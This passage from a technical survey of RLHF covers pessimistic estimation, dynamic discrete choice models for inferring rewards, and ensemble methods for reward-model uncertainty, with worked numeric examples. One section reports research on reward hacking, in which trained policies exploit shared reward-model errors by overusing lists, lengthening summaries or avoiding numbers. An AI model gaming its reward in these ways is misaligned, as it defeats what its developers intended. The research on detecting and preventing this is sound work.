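The flattery example shows why the results do not conflict. Suppose the reference policy produces responses in the same proportions as the dataset of 500 comparisons, so nearly all are flattering. With β = 1, even the best policy under the penalty gives a flattering response 99.7% of the time. Greedy sampling comes within 0.002 of that policy, but only because that policy is such a low standard.

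Now suppose the reference policy gives all four responses equally often, while the labels stay the same. When the single comparison favours flattery, greedy sampling loses 0.60 under the penalised measure, however large n is. Wu and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply because the data contain no comparisons of the plain response with a source.

The choice between the two methods therefore depends mainly on β. If the penalty is strong and the labelled responses come from the reference policy, the plain estimate is simpler and has a good guarantee. If the penalty is weak, the case for pessimism is stronger, though the sharpest results so far assume that the learner sees noisy rewards instead of preferences. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) proves that a pessimistic method has a loss of order 1/(βn) under a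 strong penalty and 1/√n under a weak one. No method can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors, and neither rate contains the exponential factor. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) also uses pessimism to remove an exponential factor in multi-step problems.

Liu (2026) proves in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* that the plain estimate can fail under a weak penalty, even when the data cover the best policy well. The failure occurs when there are many rarely seen responses and β is below roughly the largest attainable reward divided by log n, where n is the number of samples. Roughly, this is because a response with a reference probability of 1/n may appear once and look excellent by luck. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy can multiply that response's probability by up to e^(1/β), which equals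 n when β = 1/log n, so a few lucky responses can receive most of the policy's probability. With 10,000 samples, this happens at a β of about 0.11. The plain estimate therefore needs a number of samples exponential in 1/β before it is safe, which suggests that the exponential factor is not just an artefact of Wu and colleagues' proof.

### Errors outside the confidence set

All these guarantees assume that the choice model correctly describes how people choose. The confidence set covers sampling error, the part of epistemic uncertainty that comes from having too few labels, but not errors in the choice model.

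In the earlier example, annotators judged C's advantage over B more reliably than A's. The true gaps over B were 2 for A and 1 for C, but the fitted gaps were 1 for A and 2 for C. With 10,000 labels for each comparison, the standard errors are 0.02 and 0.03, and the lower bounds are 0.95 for A and 1.94 for C, so a pessimistic method selects C even though A is better.

Using a wider set helps only partly. If the rationality parameter α could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2, then, ignoring sampling error, A's true reward could exceed B's by as little as 0.5, and C's could exceed B's by as little as 1. These lower bounds are correct, but C's is higher, so the choice is still C. Direct comparisons of A with C would help more, as they do for the plain fit.

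The set is too small when labels are not independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators working in groups provide as much information as 48 independent ones. If the same ratio holds for the 1,000 comparisons of A with B, the standard error of A's gap rises from 0.06 to 0.29, and its lower bound falls from 0.28 to −0.18. A properly pessimistic method would then choose B, which neither the best guess nor the original lower bounds would have selected.

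## Learning rewards from sequences of choices

A confidence set is only as reliable as its choice model, and researchers can get that model wrong by misjudging how far ahead people look. The risk is greatest when the data are a sequence of one person's actions, such as moves in a game or turns on a drive, rather than comparisons of two responses. People choose such actions partly for the immediate reward and partly for what they lead to.

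### The dynamic discrete choice model

Economists have a standard model for sequences of choices, called dynamic discrete choice. John Rust pioneered it in 1987 to explain when Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for a bus company, replaced engines. Zurcher had to weigh the expense of a new engine now against the maintenance and breakdowns it would reduce later.

At step h, in situation s, the person takes the action a with the highest value of

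r_h(s, a) + shock(a) + η · (average of V_{h+1} over the situations that may follow).

Here r_h is the immediate reward, and V_{h+1} is what the person expects to gain from the next step onwards. The shock is a random Gumbel draw that the person feels but the observer can't see. The human discount factor η is the weight the person gives to later consequences, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The action value, Q_h(s, a), is the sum without the shock. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(Q_h(s, a)), by the same derivation as for the logistic rule.

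Suppose an action has an immediate reward of −1 and leads to a later value of 3, while the alternative is worth 0. A person with η = 0.5 values the action at −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 and takes it 62% of the time. An observer who assumes these choices reflect only immediate reward infers a reward of +0.5 instead of the true −1, and one who assumes η = 1 infers 0.5 − 3 = −2.5.

The error matters if the trained policy should give later rewards their full weight. This investment then has a full value of −1 + 3 = 2. Suppose a temptation earns 2 immediately but has a later value of −3. The same person values it at 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so they also take it 62% of the time, although its full value is −1. The table shows what an observer given the right later values would infer about each action.

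| Assumed η | Investment: reward now | Investment: full value | Temptation: reward now | Temptation: full value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| 0.5 (true) | −1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | −2.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

Assuming η = 1 makes the full value equal to the value the person acted on, so the learned policy is as short-sighted as the person and chooses the temptation. Assuming η = 0 leads to the right choice in both decisions here but gives later consequences too much weight. The policy would then reject a treat worth 2 now and −1.5 later, because its full value would be estimated as −0.25 instead of 0.5.

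A person's choices can't show whether a low η is a mistake, because they may regret their impatience or endorse it. Correcting for it therefore requires a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

A similar question is whether the shocks are passing desires or errors of judgement. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) point out in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that the economic model treats them as part of what the person wants, so the person behaves optimally given the shocks. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this model predicts the same behaviour as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in which people value some randomness in their own behaviour. In the investment example, always investing is worth 0.5 on average. Free choice is worth 0.97 by the person's own valuation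 if the shocks are passing desires, but only 0.31 if they are errors of judgement.

### From choice frequencies to rewards

Rust's method starts with a guess at the reward function, computes how a person with that reward would behave, compares the prediction with the data and adjusts the guess. Each new guess requires solving the whole planning problem again. According to Kang, the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the situation.

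Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a shortcut in 1993, known as conditional choice probability estimation. It runs the choice formula in reverse:

Q_h(s, a) − Q_h(s, a₀) = log(P(a | s) / P(a₀ | s)).

For the investment, this gives log(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.5 without solving a planning problem. The classical version does need an estimate of how likely each action is to lead to each situation, which is hard to get when there are many possible situations.

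The formula gives only differences between action values. Kang restates a theorem by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar that describes the resulting ambiguity exactly. Take any function Φ of the situation, and change the reward to

r(s, a) + Φ(s) − η · (average of Φ over the situations that may follow).

This is the only kind of change that leaves the person's behaviour the same, as long as η and the transition probabilities are fixed. Economists usually remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of an anchor action a₀ in every situation, typically at zero. In the bus study, the anchor is replacing the engine, because its cost is known.

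Kang calls the anchor a normalisation, meaning that it doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. That is right for explaining the person's choices, and for planning with the person's own η. A policy that counts later rewards in full is different. Adding up the changed rewards over the situations s₁ to s_H of an episode gives

learned total = true total + Φ(s₁) + (1 − η) · (Φ(s₂) + … + Φ(s_H)).

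With η = 1, only the constant Φ(s₁) remains. With η = 0.5, if the method sets the anchor's action value to zero everywhere but the anchor is really worth 4 in one later situation, the learned total for any path through that situation is 2 too low. The policy will then tend to avoid that situation, even though the person has a good option there. The value assumed for the anchor therefore has to be correct.

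### DCPPO in three stages

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li, Yang and Wang (2023) combine this approach with pessimism. Their method, DCPPO (dynamic-choice pessimistic policy optimisation), starts from n episodes, in each of which one person takes H actions. The data include situations and actions but no rewards.

**Estimating action values.** For each step h, the method chooses the function Q̂_h that maximises the average over episodes of

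Q(s, a) − log(sum over all actions a′ of e^(Q(s, a′))).

This is maximum likelihood for a choice among several actions. It yields estimated choice probabilities P̂ and a value for each situation:

V̂_h(s) = sum over actions of P̂(a | s) · Q̂_h(s, a).

This formula leaves out the benefit of following one's passing desires, so it gives the 0.31 in the investment example rather than the 0.97. Li and colleagues note that other definitions exist and would not complicate their analysis. Using the wrong definition would still bias the learned rewards. If people look forward to following their desires, the next stage overstates the reward of actions that lead to open choices, by up to 0.69η when there are two options.

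Li and colleagues set the anchor's action value to zero, not just its immediate reward. Their theory also assumes every reward is between 0 and 1, so the anchor must give no reward and lead only to situations where no reward is possible, which in effect ends the episode. No other action can then be worth less than the anchor, so the anchor must be the action the person chooses least often, or tie for least often. The investment example fits the formulas but not the theorems, because its reward is negative.

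**Removing later value.** The second stage finds the reward function that minimises

sum over episodes of (r(s, a) + η · V̂_{h+1}(s′) − Q̂_h(s, a))² + λ · (penalty on the size of r),

where s′ is the situation that followed. Suppose the investment's later value is either 6 or 0 with equal probability. Subtracting half of it from 0.5 gives −2.5 in some episodes and 0.5 in others, and the regression averages them to −1. This avoids estimating the transition probabilities.

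In the main result, the reward is a weighted sum of d known features φ(s, a), and the stage becomes ridge regression. The error in the estimated reward of an action is then at most a multiple of

u_h(s, a) = √(φ(s, a)ᵀ (Λ_h + λI)⁻¹ φ(s, a)),

where Λ_h adds up φφᵀ over the actions in the data at step h. As in the pessimistic methods for comparisons, the error bound is small in directions that the data cover well.

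**Planning with a penalty.** The third stage is pessimistic value iteration, which Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) introduced in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* for data that include rewards. It works backwards from the last step, computing

Q̃_h(s, a) = r̂_h(s, a) + (estimated average of Ṽ_{h+1}) − b · u_h(s, a),

limits the result to the range from 0 to H − h + 1, and picks the action with the highest value. That value becomes Ṽ_h(s) for the step before. The discount factor η doesn't appear, because the policy is meant to maximise total reward without the person's impatience.

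The penalties add up over the steps of a plan. Suppose an unfamiliar three-step plan has an estimated total of 6 and a penalty of 0.8 per step, while a familiar three-step plan has an estimated total of 5 and a penalty of 0.1 per step. The penalised totals are 3.6 and 4.7, so the policy follows the familiar plan.

Jin and colleagues prove that if the penalty b is at least as large as the error in each step's estimate, the policy's total reward falls short of the optimum by at most twice the sum of the penalties along the optimal policy's path. When the data include rewards, b has to account only for the error in the estimated average of reward plus later value. In DCPPO, b must also account for the errors from the first two stages, which makes it much larger.

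### What the guarantee is worth

Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, DCPPO's policy falls short of the optimal total reward by at most

constant × (1 + η) · |A| · d^(3/2) · H² · e^H · √(log(dHn/δ) / n),

where |A| is the number of actions. Apart from (1 + η) · |A| · e^H, this has the same form as Jin and colleagues' bound with observed rewards. That factor is the price of inferring rewards from choices.

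The exponential factor comes from the first stage. The squared error in the choice probabilities shrinks as 1/n without an exponential factor, but the bound on the squared error in the action values includes e^(2H). Over H steps, an action can be worth up to H more than the anchor. When the gap is that large, the person chooses the anchor only about once for every e^H times they choose the other action, or once for every 22,000 times when H = 10. A few thousand episodes would probably contain no such choice, and the formula uses the logarithm of its frequency. To keep the bound the same, each extra step requires more than e² (about 7.4) times as many episodes. Li and colleagues leave open whether better analysis could remove this factor.

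The bound is too loose to be informative at realistic sizes. With ten steps, two actions, five features and η = 0.5, and with the constant and the logarithm set to 1, the bound falls below 10, the largest possible total reward, only after about 55 trillion episodes.

The e^10 factor looks unnecessarily large for short-sighted people. When every reward is at most 1, no action value can exceed 1/(1 − η), which is 2 for η = 0.5. Since the method takes η as known, it could limit its estimates to that range. The same proof should then give e² in place of e^10, and about 6 million episodes would be enough for the same target. For η = 0.9, the limit is 10, so this change would not help.

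The guarantee also needs single-policy coverage. At every step,

Λ_h ≥ c · n · (average of φφᵀ under the optimal policy),

in the sense that the data contain at least this much information in every direction. Because the choice model gives every action some probability, coverage is rarely zero, but the constant c can be tiny, and the bound grows as 1/√c. If the best plan consists of ten investments in a row and the person makes each one 62% of the time, 0.9% of episodes follow it to the end. If the person makes each one 20% of the time, about one episode in ten million does. The people whose short-sightedness most needs correcting therefore provide the least evidence about the alternative.

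Li and colleagues use kernel methods to extend the result to some nonlinear rewards, setting η to 1 for simplicity, but the exponential factor remains. The main text has no experiments, so it offers no evidence of how DCPPO performs on real or simulated choices.

### Learning how far ahead people look

DCPPO assumes η is known. In the investment example, each error of 0.1 in η shifts the estimated reward by 0.3. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions* (Liu and Lin, 2026) shows when choices over time are enough to determine η.

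In their example, a firm decides at three dates whether to repair a machine. An unrepaired machine is worn at the next date with probability 0.25 if it is in good condition now, and 0.75 if it is already worn. A repair lowers each probability by 0.20.

| Date | Repairs when in good condition | Repairs when worn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.15% | 57.67% |
| 2 | 27.19% | 60.23% |
| 3 | 33.63% | 67.26% |

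The cost and immediate benefit of a repair are the same at every date. Subtracting the log odds of repair at date 2 from those at date 1, for machines in the same condition, therefore cancels them. What remains is η times an unknown change in later value. The third date supplies a second equation, which removes the unknown:

change in log odds from date 1 to 2 = η × (a quantity computed from the choices at dates 2 and 3 and the wear probabilities).

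For machines in good condition, this reads −0.1057 = η × (−0.1321), so η = 0.80.

If the firm repaired at the same rates on every date, any value of η would fit the data. Estimation also takes a lot of data. In a simulation with four machine conditions and seven dates, the more informative of two versions still had a typical error in η of 0.055 with a million observed sequences.

The method can't simply be added to DCPPO, because it needs rewards that stay constant from date to date, while DCPPO allows a different reward function at each step. If the benefit of a repair changed between dates, the calculation would count the change as later value and give the wrong η.

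Choices by several people who want the same thing but differ in patience also provide evidence about their shared reward. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), a simulation with one reward and two known discount factors, 0.95 and 0.25, recovered the reward with errors about a tenth as large as with one discount factor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where the discount factors are unknown. It proves that, for one common method, wrong discount factors lead either to no reward that explains everyone's behaviour, or to a single reward that does but may be false. In its tests with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward to fit, so the data often determined both the discount factors and the reward. This depends on the experts sharing a reward, but two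 doctors who take patients off ventilators at different speeds may differ in how they weigh the risks rather than in patience.

A constant η may be wrong, because many people favour today over tomorrow much more strongly than one future day over the next. Liu and Lin compare their method with a model that has a separate factor for this present bias. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) examines what behaviour can reveal about the rewards of such people. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) solves the reverse problem of inferring how someone discounts from when they switch actions, given a known reward. A team could measure people's discounting this way on tasks with known rewards, then use the result on other tasks.

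### Other assumptions

DCPPO assumes that one person made all the choices. If people with different rewards contribute episodes, the first stage fits a mixture of their choices, and the recovered reward may not match anyone's. *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2026) develops estimation methods for cases where people differ in ways the data do not record.

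DCPPO lets rewards differ from step to step within a game, but it doesn't account for preferences that drift from one game to the next. If a player values caution more at step 9 than at step 1 of every game, the method will learn this. But if the player becomes more cautious after the first 500 games, the method pools the old and new choices at each step, just as an ordinary reward model pools old and new labels.

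Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, drop the assumption of linear rewards. They train a neural network to predict the choices and to satisfy the equation that links each action value to the next step's values. Simply squaring the mismatch in each observed transition would bias the network towards values that vary little between possible next situations, even with more data, so they add a term that corrects for this. DCPPO avoids the problem because it fixes the later values before it fits the reward. In simulated versions of the bus-engine problem, including one with a very large number of possible situations, Kang et al.'s method matched or outperformed existing ones. It still needs an anchor action, as did *Deep PQR* (2020), an earlier method for learning rewards with neural networks.

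Van der Laan and colleagues also allow flexible rewards, and derive valid confidence intervals for quantities such as the total reward of a proposed policy. They can compare policies under the person's own discount factor without identifying the reward, by using the logarithm of the choice probabilities instead. The two differ only by a change of the Φ kind, which shifts every policy's total equally. They still treat the discount factor as known, since learning it requires further assumptions or data.

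These more flexible methods still assume that the Gumbel shocks are independent across actions and steps. That assumption fails when someone is tired and judges poorly throughout an episode. The model also assumes that people correctly predict the results of their actions. Someone who skips an investment because they don't know about its later value looks exactly like someone who is impatient. Dandekar and colleagues' work on labellers' mistaken beliefs suggests this is a realistic worry.

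### How far the model fits language-model data

The dynamic model adds nothing for ordinary preference labels, which involve a single step and two options. In this case, DCPPO's first stage is the Bradley-Terry fit, and its second stage has no later value to subtract.

The example answers that contractors write for the first stage of RLHF are sequences of actions, where each action is a word or word fragment. But a language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of these, none is an obvious anchor, and the factor e^H is about 10^43 for a 100-word answer.

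Logs of conversations with an assistant are a better match. At each turn, a user can rephrase the request, ask a follow-up question, accept the answer or leave. Rephrasing takes effort now but may bring a better answer later, so fitting a model that ignores later value would wrongly suggest that users enjoy rephrasing. Leaving is a natural anchor because it ends the episode, and many conversations are short enough to keep the exponential factor small.

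The remaining assumptions fit less well. The logs come from many users, most with few conversations, and the situation at each turn is the whole text so far. Users often can't tell whether rephrasing will help, and their guesses change as they get to know the assistant. The value of leaving also varies, because one user may have got what they came for while another has given up. Setting both values to zero would teach the policy to value solved and abandoned problems equally.

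## Measuring reward uncertainty and penalising it

When rewards are linear, a matrix of feature differences shows how much evidence supports each estimate. A neural reward model with billions of parameters has no such formula, so researchers estimate its uncertainty in other ways and lower the rewards that look least reliable. Whether this protects the policy depends on which kind of uncertainty the estimate captures.

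### Four ways to estimate uncertainty

The most common method is an ensemble, a set of reward models trained on the same labels from different random starting points. The models give similar scores where the labels determine the reward and different scores elsewhere, so the spread of their scores measures epistemic uncertainty. Versions that need less compute train several small output heads on one frozen language model, or several adapters (small sets of extra weights). Dropout instead uses a single network and switches off random parts of it on each pass.

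An ensemble can also separate epistemic uncertainty from randomness in people's choices. If every member predicts a 50% chance that response A beats B, the label's variance is 0.25, all of it from randomness in the choice. If half the members predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average prediction and the total variance are the same, but 0.16 of the variance comes from disagreement between members and only 0.09 from the randomness predicted by each member.

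A Bayesian last layer keeps the language model's features z fixed and treats only the final weights as uncertain. The standard error of a response's reward is then approximately √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H adds up the evidence in each direction of feature space. Like the penalty in pessimistic MLE, which has the same form, it measures epistemic uncertainty. In the full version, H gives more weight to pairs whose responses have similar predicted rewards. *RewardUQ* uses the common shortcut of dropping these weights, so its uncertainty estimate depends on which pairs people compared but not on which responses they preferred.

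A mean-variance model predicts a mean and a variance for each response's reward, because it assumes that the reward varies from one judgement to the next. The variance is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, but it can barely be identified from preference labels. If 73% of labels favour one response over another, a mean reward gap of 1 with no variance fits them about as well as a gap of 2 with a combined variance of 7.5 across the two responses.

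A quantile model predicts several points of a distribution, such as the values that 5%, 50% and 95% of ratings fall below. It usually learns from ratings of single responses. The distance between the outer points mainly reflects how much ratings vary among responses that the model represents similarly. The outer points can also lie at different distances from the median, which captures skew that a variance would miss.

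The Bradley-Terry loss ignores any constant added to all the rewards for a prompt, so each ensemble member may learn a different constant. If five members score a response at 2 and one of them then adds 10 to all its rewards, the variance rises from 0 to 20, although no member's ranking has changed. The ensemble's minimum would follow whichever member had the lowest constant. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore add a small penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's rewards towards zero. RewardUQ uses the same penalty and warns that people often overlook this step.

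### Combining five scores

Suppose an ensemble of five reward models scores two responses, P and Q. All five give P a 2. Four give Q a 4, and the fifth gives it −3. The variance of Q's scores is 9.8.

| Rule | P | Q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2.6 | Q |
| Median | 2 | 4 | Q |
| Minimum | 2 | −3 | P |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 2 | −0.53 | P |
| Mean minus variance/(2β), β = 2 | 2 | 0.15 | P |
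| Mean minus variance/(2β), β = 0.5 | 2 | −7.2 | P |

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) tests the mean, the minimum and a variance penalty with an adjustable weight λ as ways to combine scores from several reward models. The minimum needs no tuning and protects the policy as long as at least one model doesn't score the response too high. The mean offers less protection because a very high score from a single model can raise it.

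In the last row, with β = 0.5, the rule scores Q at −7.2, although no member scores it below −3. (Coste and colleagues divide by the number of members instead of one less when computing the variance, which gives −5.2.) The variance penalty is also the same whether an outlying score is high or low. If four members gave a response 1.2 and one gave it 8.2, the mean and variance would match Q's, so the response would also get −7.2, even though every member scored it above zero.

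### One formula behind the rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from a single formula. They treat a response's reward as a random quantity with distribution p, for example an equal chance of each member's score. An imaginary adversary may replace p with another distribution q to make the response look worse, but pays τ for each unit of KL divergence between the two. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

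minimum over q of [average of r under q + τ · KL(q‖p)].

The solution uses the same step as the formula for the best policy. Define

q*(r) = p(r) · e^(−r/τ) / C, where C is the average of e^(−r/τ) under p.

Writing out the KL divergence between q and q* and rearranging shows that the total in brackets equals

τ · KL(q‖q*) − τ · log C.

This is lowest when q = q*, so the effective reward is

−τ · log E[e^(−r/τ)],

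where E is the average under p. For Q with τ = 2, the adversary raises the weight on the dissenting member from 20% to 89%, and the effective reward is −0.01.

The three rules follow from this formula.

- When τ is very large, any change to p costs too much, so the effective reward is the mean.
- When τ is close to zero, the lowest score dominates the average of e^(−r/τ). If one of k members gives that score, the effective reward is about the minimum plus τ · log k, which approaches the minimum.
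- When p is a normal distribution, E[e^(−r/τ)] equals exp(−mean/τ + variance/(2τ²)), so the effective reward is exactly the mean minus variance/(2τ).

For other distributions, the variance penalty gives only the first two terms of a series, and later terms depend on how skewed the scores are. Hahami and colleagues set τ equal to the KL coefficient β. The next table compares the exact formula with the variance penalty for Q.

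| β | Exact effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.56 | 2.55 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 2.11 |
| 2 | −0.01 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | −2.20 | −7.2 |
| 0.1 | −2.84 | −46.4 |

The exact formula and the penalised score agree when β is large. When β is small, the exact formula stays above the lowest score, while the penalised score falls without limit. The exact formula gives Q a higher value than P only when β is above about 7.7.

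Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles. With five members, the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%, and estimates of the later terms are worse. A score below every member's can make sense if the five are a small sample from a normal distribution with a long lower tail. The exact formula can't give a score below the lowest member's, so it may penalise uncertainty too little. But the exact formula seems the better choice for the small β that RLHF often uses, because the variance penalty's drop from 2.6 to −46.4 depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the tail.

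Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that setting τ equal to β is a choice. Unlike β, τ controls how heavily to penalise disagreement about the reward. If a team lowers β because it trusts its reward model, the tied formula also lowers τ, which increases the penalty for disagreement.

Judging by Coste and colleagues' settings, the tied value may be far too strong. One of their training runs used a variance weight of 0.1 and a KL coefficient of 0.01, for which the tied weight would be 1/(2 × 0.01) = 50. Hahami and colleagues suggest that an adjustable weight may be compensating for badly calibrated variances, but their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show which value works better.

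### What ensembles achieved

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of ensembles against overoptimisation in language models. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels. They trained five smaller reward models on the same data. All five started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data.

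The team first used the ensemble to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses to each prompt. Ensembles improved final quality over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. With flipped labels, quality eventually fell as the number of candidates grew when responses were scored by the ensemble's mean reward, but not when they were scored by the minimum or with the variance penalty.

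In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it, with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered quality substantially. The variance penalty helped by limiting disagreement between ensemble members. With flipped labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean reward, but only about 20% with the penalty. Ensembles of four and five members worked about equally well, and ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

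Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference labels for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch, identical except for the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. The standard deviation of the 25 models' accuracies on held-out comparisons was less than one percentage point for both summarising and helpful dialogue. Yet two models pretrained with different seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

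They then compared ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members had the same pretraining. The figures that follow are for summarisation with 3-billion-parameter reward models. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than one from the starting policy.

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
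| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five members, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five members, different pretraining | 90.0% |

Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tended to overrate the same responses. An ensemble made by fine-tuning one language model several times, as Coste and colleagues did, therefore understates the uncertainty. Pretraining each member separately helps, but few teams can afford to do that just for a reward model.

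In these experiments, the rule for combining rewards mattered less than which reward models were in the ensemble. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. Coste and colleagues found more benefit from conservative rules, perhaps because flipping a quarter of the labels made individual reward models more erratic.

Later work reduced the compute that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three linear heads on one shared network led to policies about as good as those trained with three separate reward models. However, heads that share a network are even less likely than separate models to make different mistakes.

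### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found five kinds of reward hacking that even the more diverse ensembles did not prevent. After training with the ensemble for helpfulness, policies wrote about half of their responses as lists, compared with about 8% of responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. Policies trained for factual accuracy instead wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which reduced the opportunities for error.

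These shared errors have at least two causes. Labellers slightly preferred longer summaries, and training exaggerated that preference. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so the labels did not favour them. That error arose because the members had all generalised from ordinary responses in the same wrong way. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles represent uncertainty well for close decisions but tend to underestimate it far from the training data, which is where optimisation takes the policy.

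Disagreement is even less useful against a bias that all annotators share, because every member learns that bias, even if each trains on a different sample of the labels. In the earlier example, if all five members had scored Q at 4, every rule in the table would have returned 4, however bad Q was.

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for the ensemble mean. As the ensemble grows, the trained policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the average reward model, and the difference shrinks as one over the square root of the number of members. If the members' errors average to zero, the policy in the limit is as good as one trained on the true reward. If they don't, the trained policy converges to one that exploits the shared error.

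If every ensemble member overrates lists by 0.5 and β = 0.1, the variance penalty is zero and the policy multiplies the odds of a list by an extra e^5, or about 148. The theorem's guarantee is also weak for small β, because its bound contains a constant that can be as large as e^(2R/β)/β, where R is the largest reward. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 5 billion.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to remove shared biases inside the reward model. Their Bayesian model builds each reward from a small number of non-negative factors, which limits its capacity to fit accidental patterns such as response length. They report substantially less overoptimisation than with strong existing methods. This approach seems well suited to removing patterns that add little to the fit. But a length bias in the labels themselves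 improves the fit, so a sparse model would tend to keep it.

### Which estimate is most accurate

Most early work used one method of estimating uncertainty without comparing it with others. RewardUQ compared four: an ensemble of 20 small heads, an ensemble of eight adapters, dropout and a Bayesian last layer. It trained them on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons for reward models.

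A good estimate has to be well calibrated, so that responses given a 70% chance of winning win about 70% of the time. The expected calibration error, which is the average difference between predicted and observed win rates, stayed below 0.1 in most settings. A second measure checks the ends of the confidence intervals, and its error was typically below 0.04. This is weaker evidence because the measure penalises only intervals that are too narrow, so an interval from 0% to 100% would get a perfect score.

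RewardUQ therefore also uses a ranking score that rewards a model for being confident when it is right and penalises it for being confident when it is wrong. The Bayesian last layer scored best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads on UltraFeedback.

The underlying language model mattered more than the method. The Bayesian layer and the ensemble of heads both leave the language model's features unchanged, and both did much better when that model had already been trained on 26 million preference pairs. Gains in the ranking score diminished as models grew larger, which RewardUQ attributes to overconfidence. For a team with limited computing power, a good existing reward model with a Bayesian last layer therefore looks like a better starting point than an ensemble built on a general-purpose model.

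RewardUQ trained no policies, and its calibration results have the same limit as accuracy on held-out comparisons. An estimate can be well calibrated on ordinary answers and still miss the sudden popularity of lists.

### Using uncertainty during GRPO training

Many current systems train the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and gives each one an "advantage", which is the response's reward minus the group's mean reward, all divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

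One badly overrated response can therefore distort the advantages of the whole group. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a brief, practical tip. A concise answer gets a reward of 8, and a long one full of bold text and buzzwords gets 20. The group's mean reward is 9, so the concise answer has a negative advantage (−0.15) and the long one a positive advantage (+1.66).

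Their method, UARM, replaces the usual reward model with a quantile model and uses the median as the reward. It then adjusts the intervals on held-out ratings so that they contain the actual rating about 90% of the time. During GRPO training, UARM converts the width of each interval into a noise variance. It subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards to get a "signal" variance, and computes

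advantage = [signal variance / (signal variance + this response's noise variance)] × (reward − group mean) / √(signal variance).

If the noise variance is 100 for the long answer and 1 for the other three responses in the group, the signal variance is about 18. The long answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40, as intended. But the concise answer's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.22, because UARM still subtracts the ordinary mean from each reward, and the long answer has inflated that mean. UARM can shrink an advantage based on an unreliable reward, but it can't make a wrongly negative advantage positive. A mean that gave uncertain rewards less weight would address this.

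The conversion from width to noise also appears to overestimate the noise. It divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.64, but for a normal distribution, 1.64 standard deviations is only half the width. This makes the noise variance four times too large. When the estimated noise exceeds the group's total variance, the advantages shrink to almost nothing and the policy learns very little from that group.

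Pan and colleagues tested how well each method's uncertainty estimates identify its reliable predictions. They measured R², the share of the variation in ratings that a method's predictions explained, on the half of the test set where that method's estimated uncertainty was lowest.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate, random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
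| Dropout | 0.369 | 0.607 | 0.863 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best competing method | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

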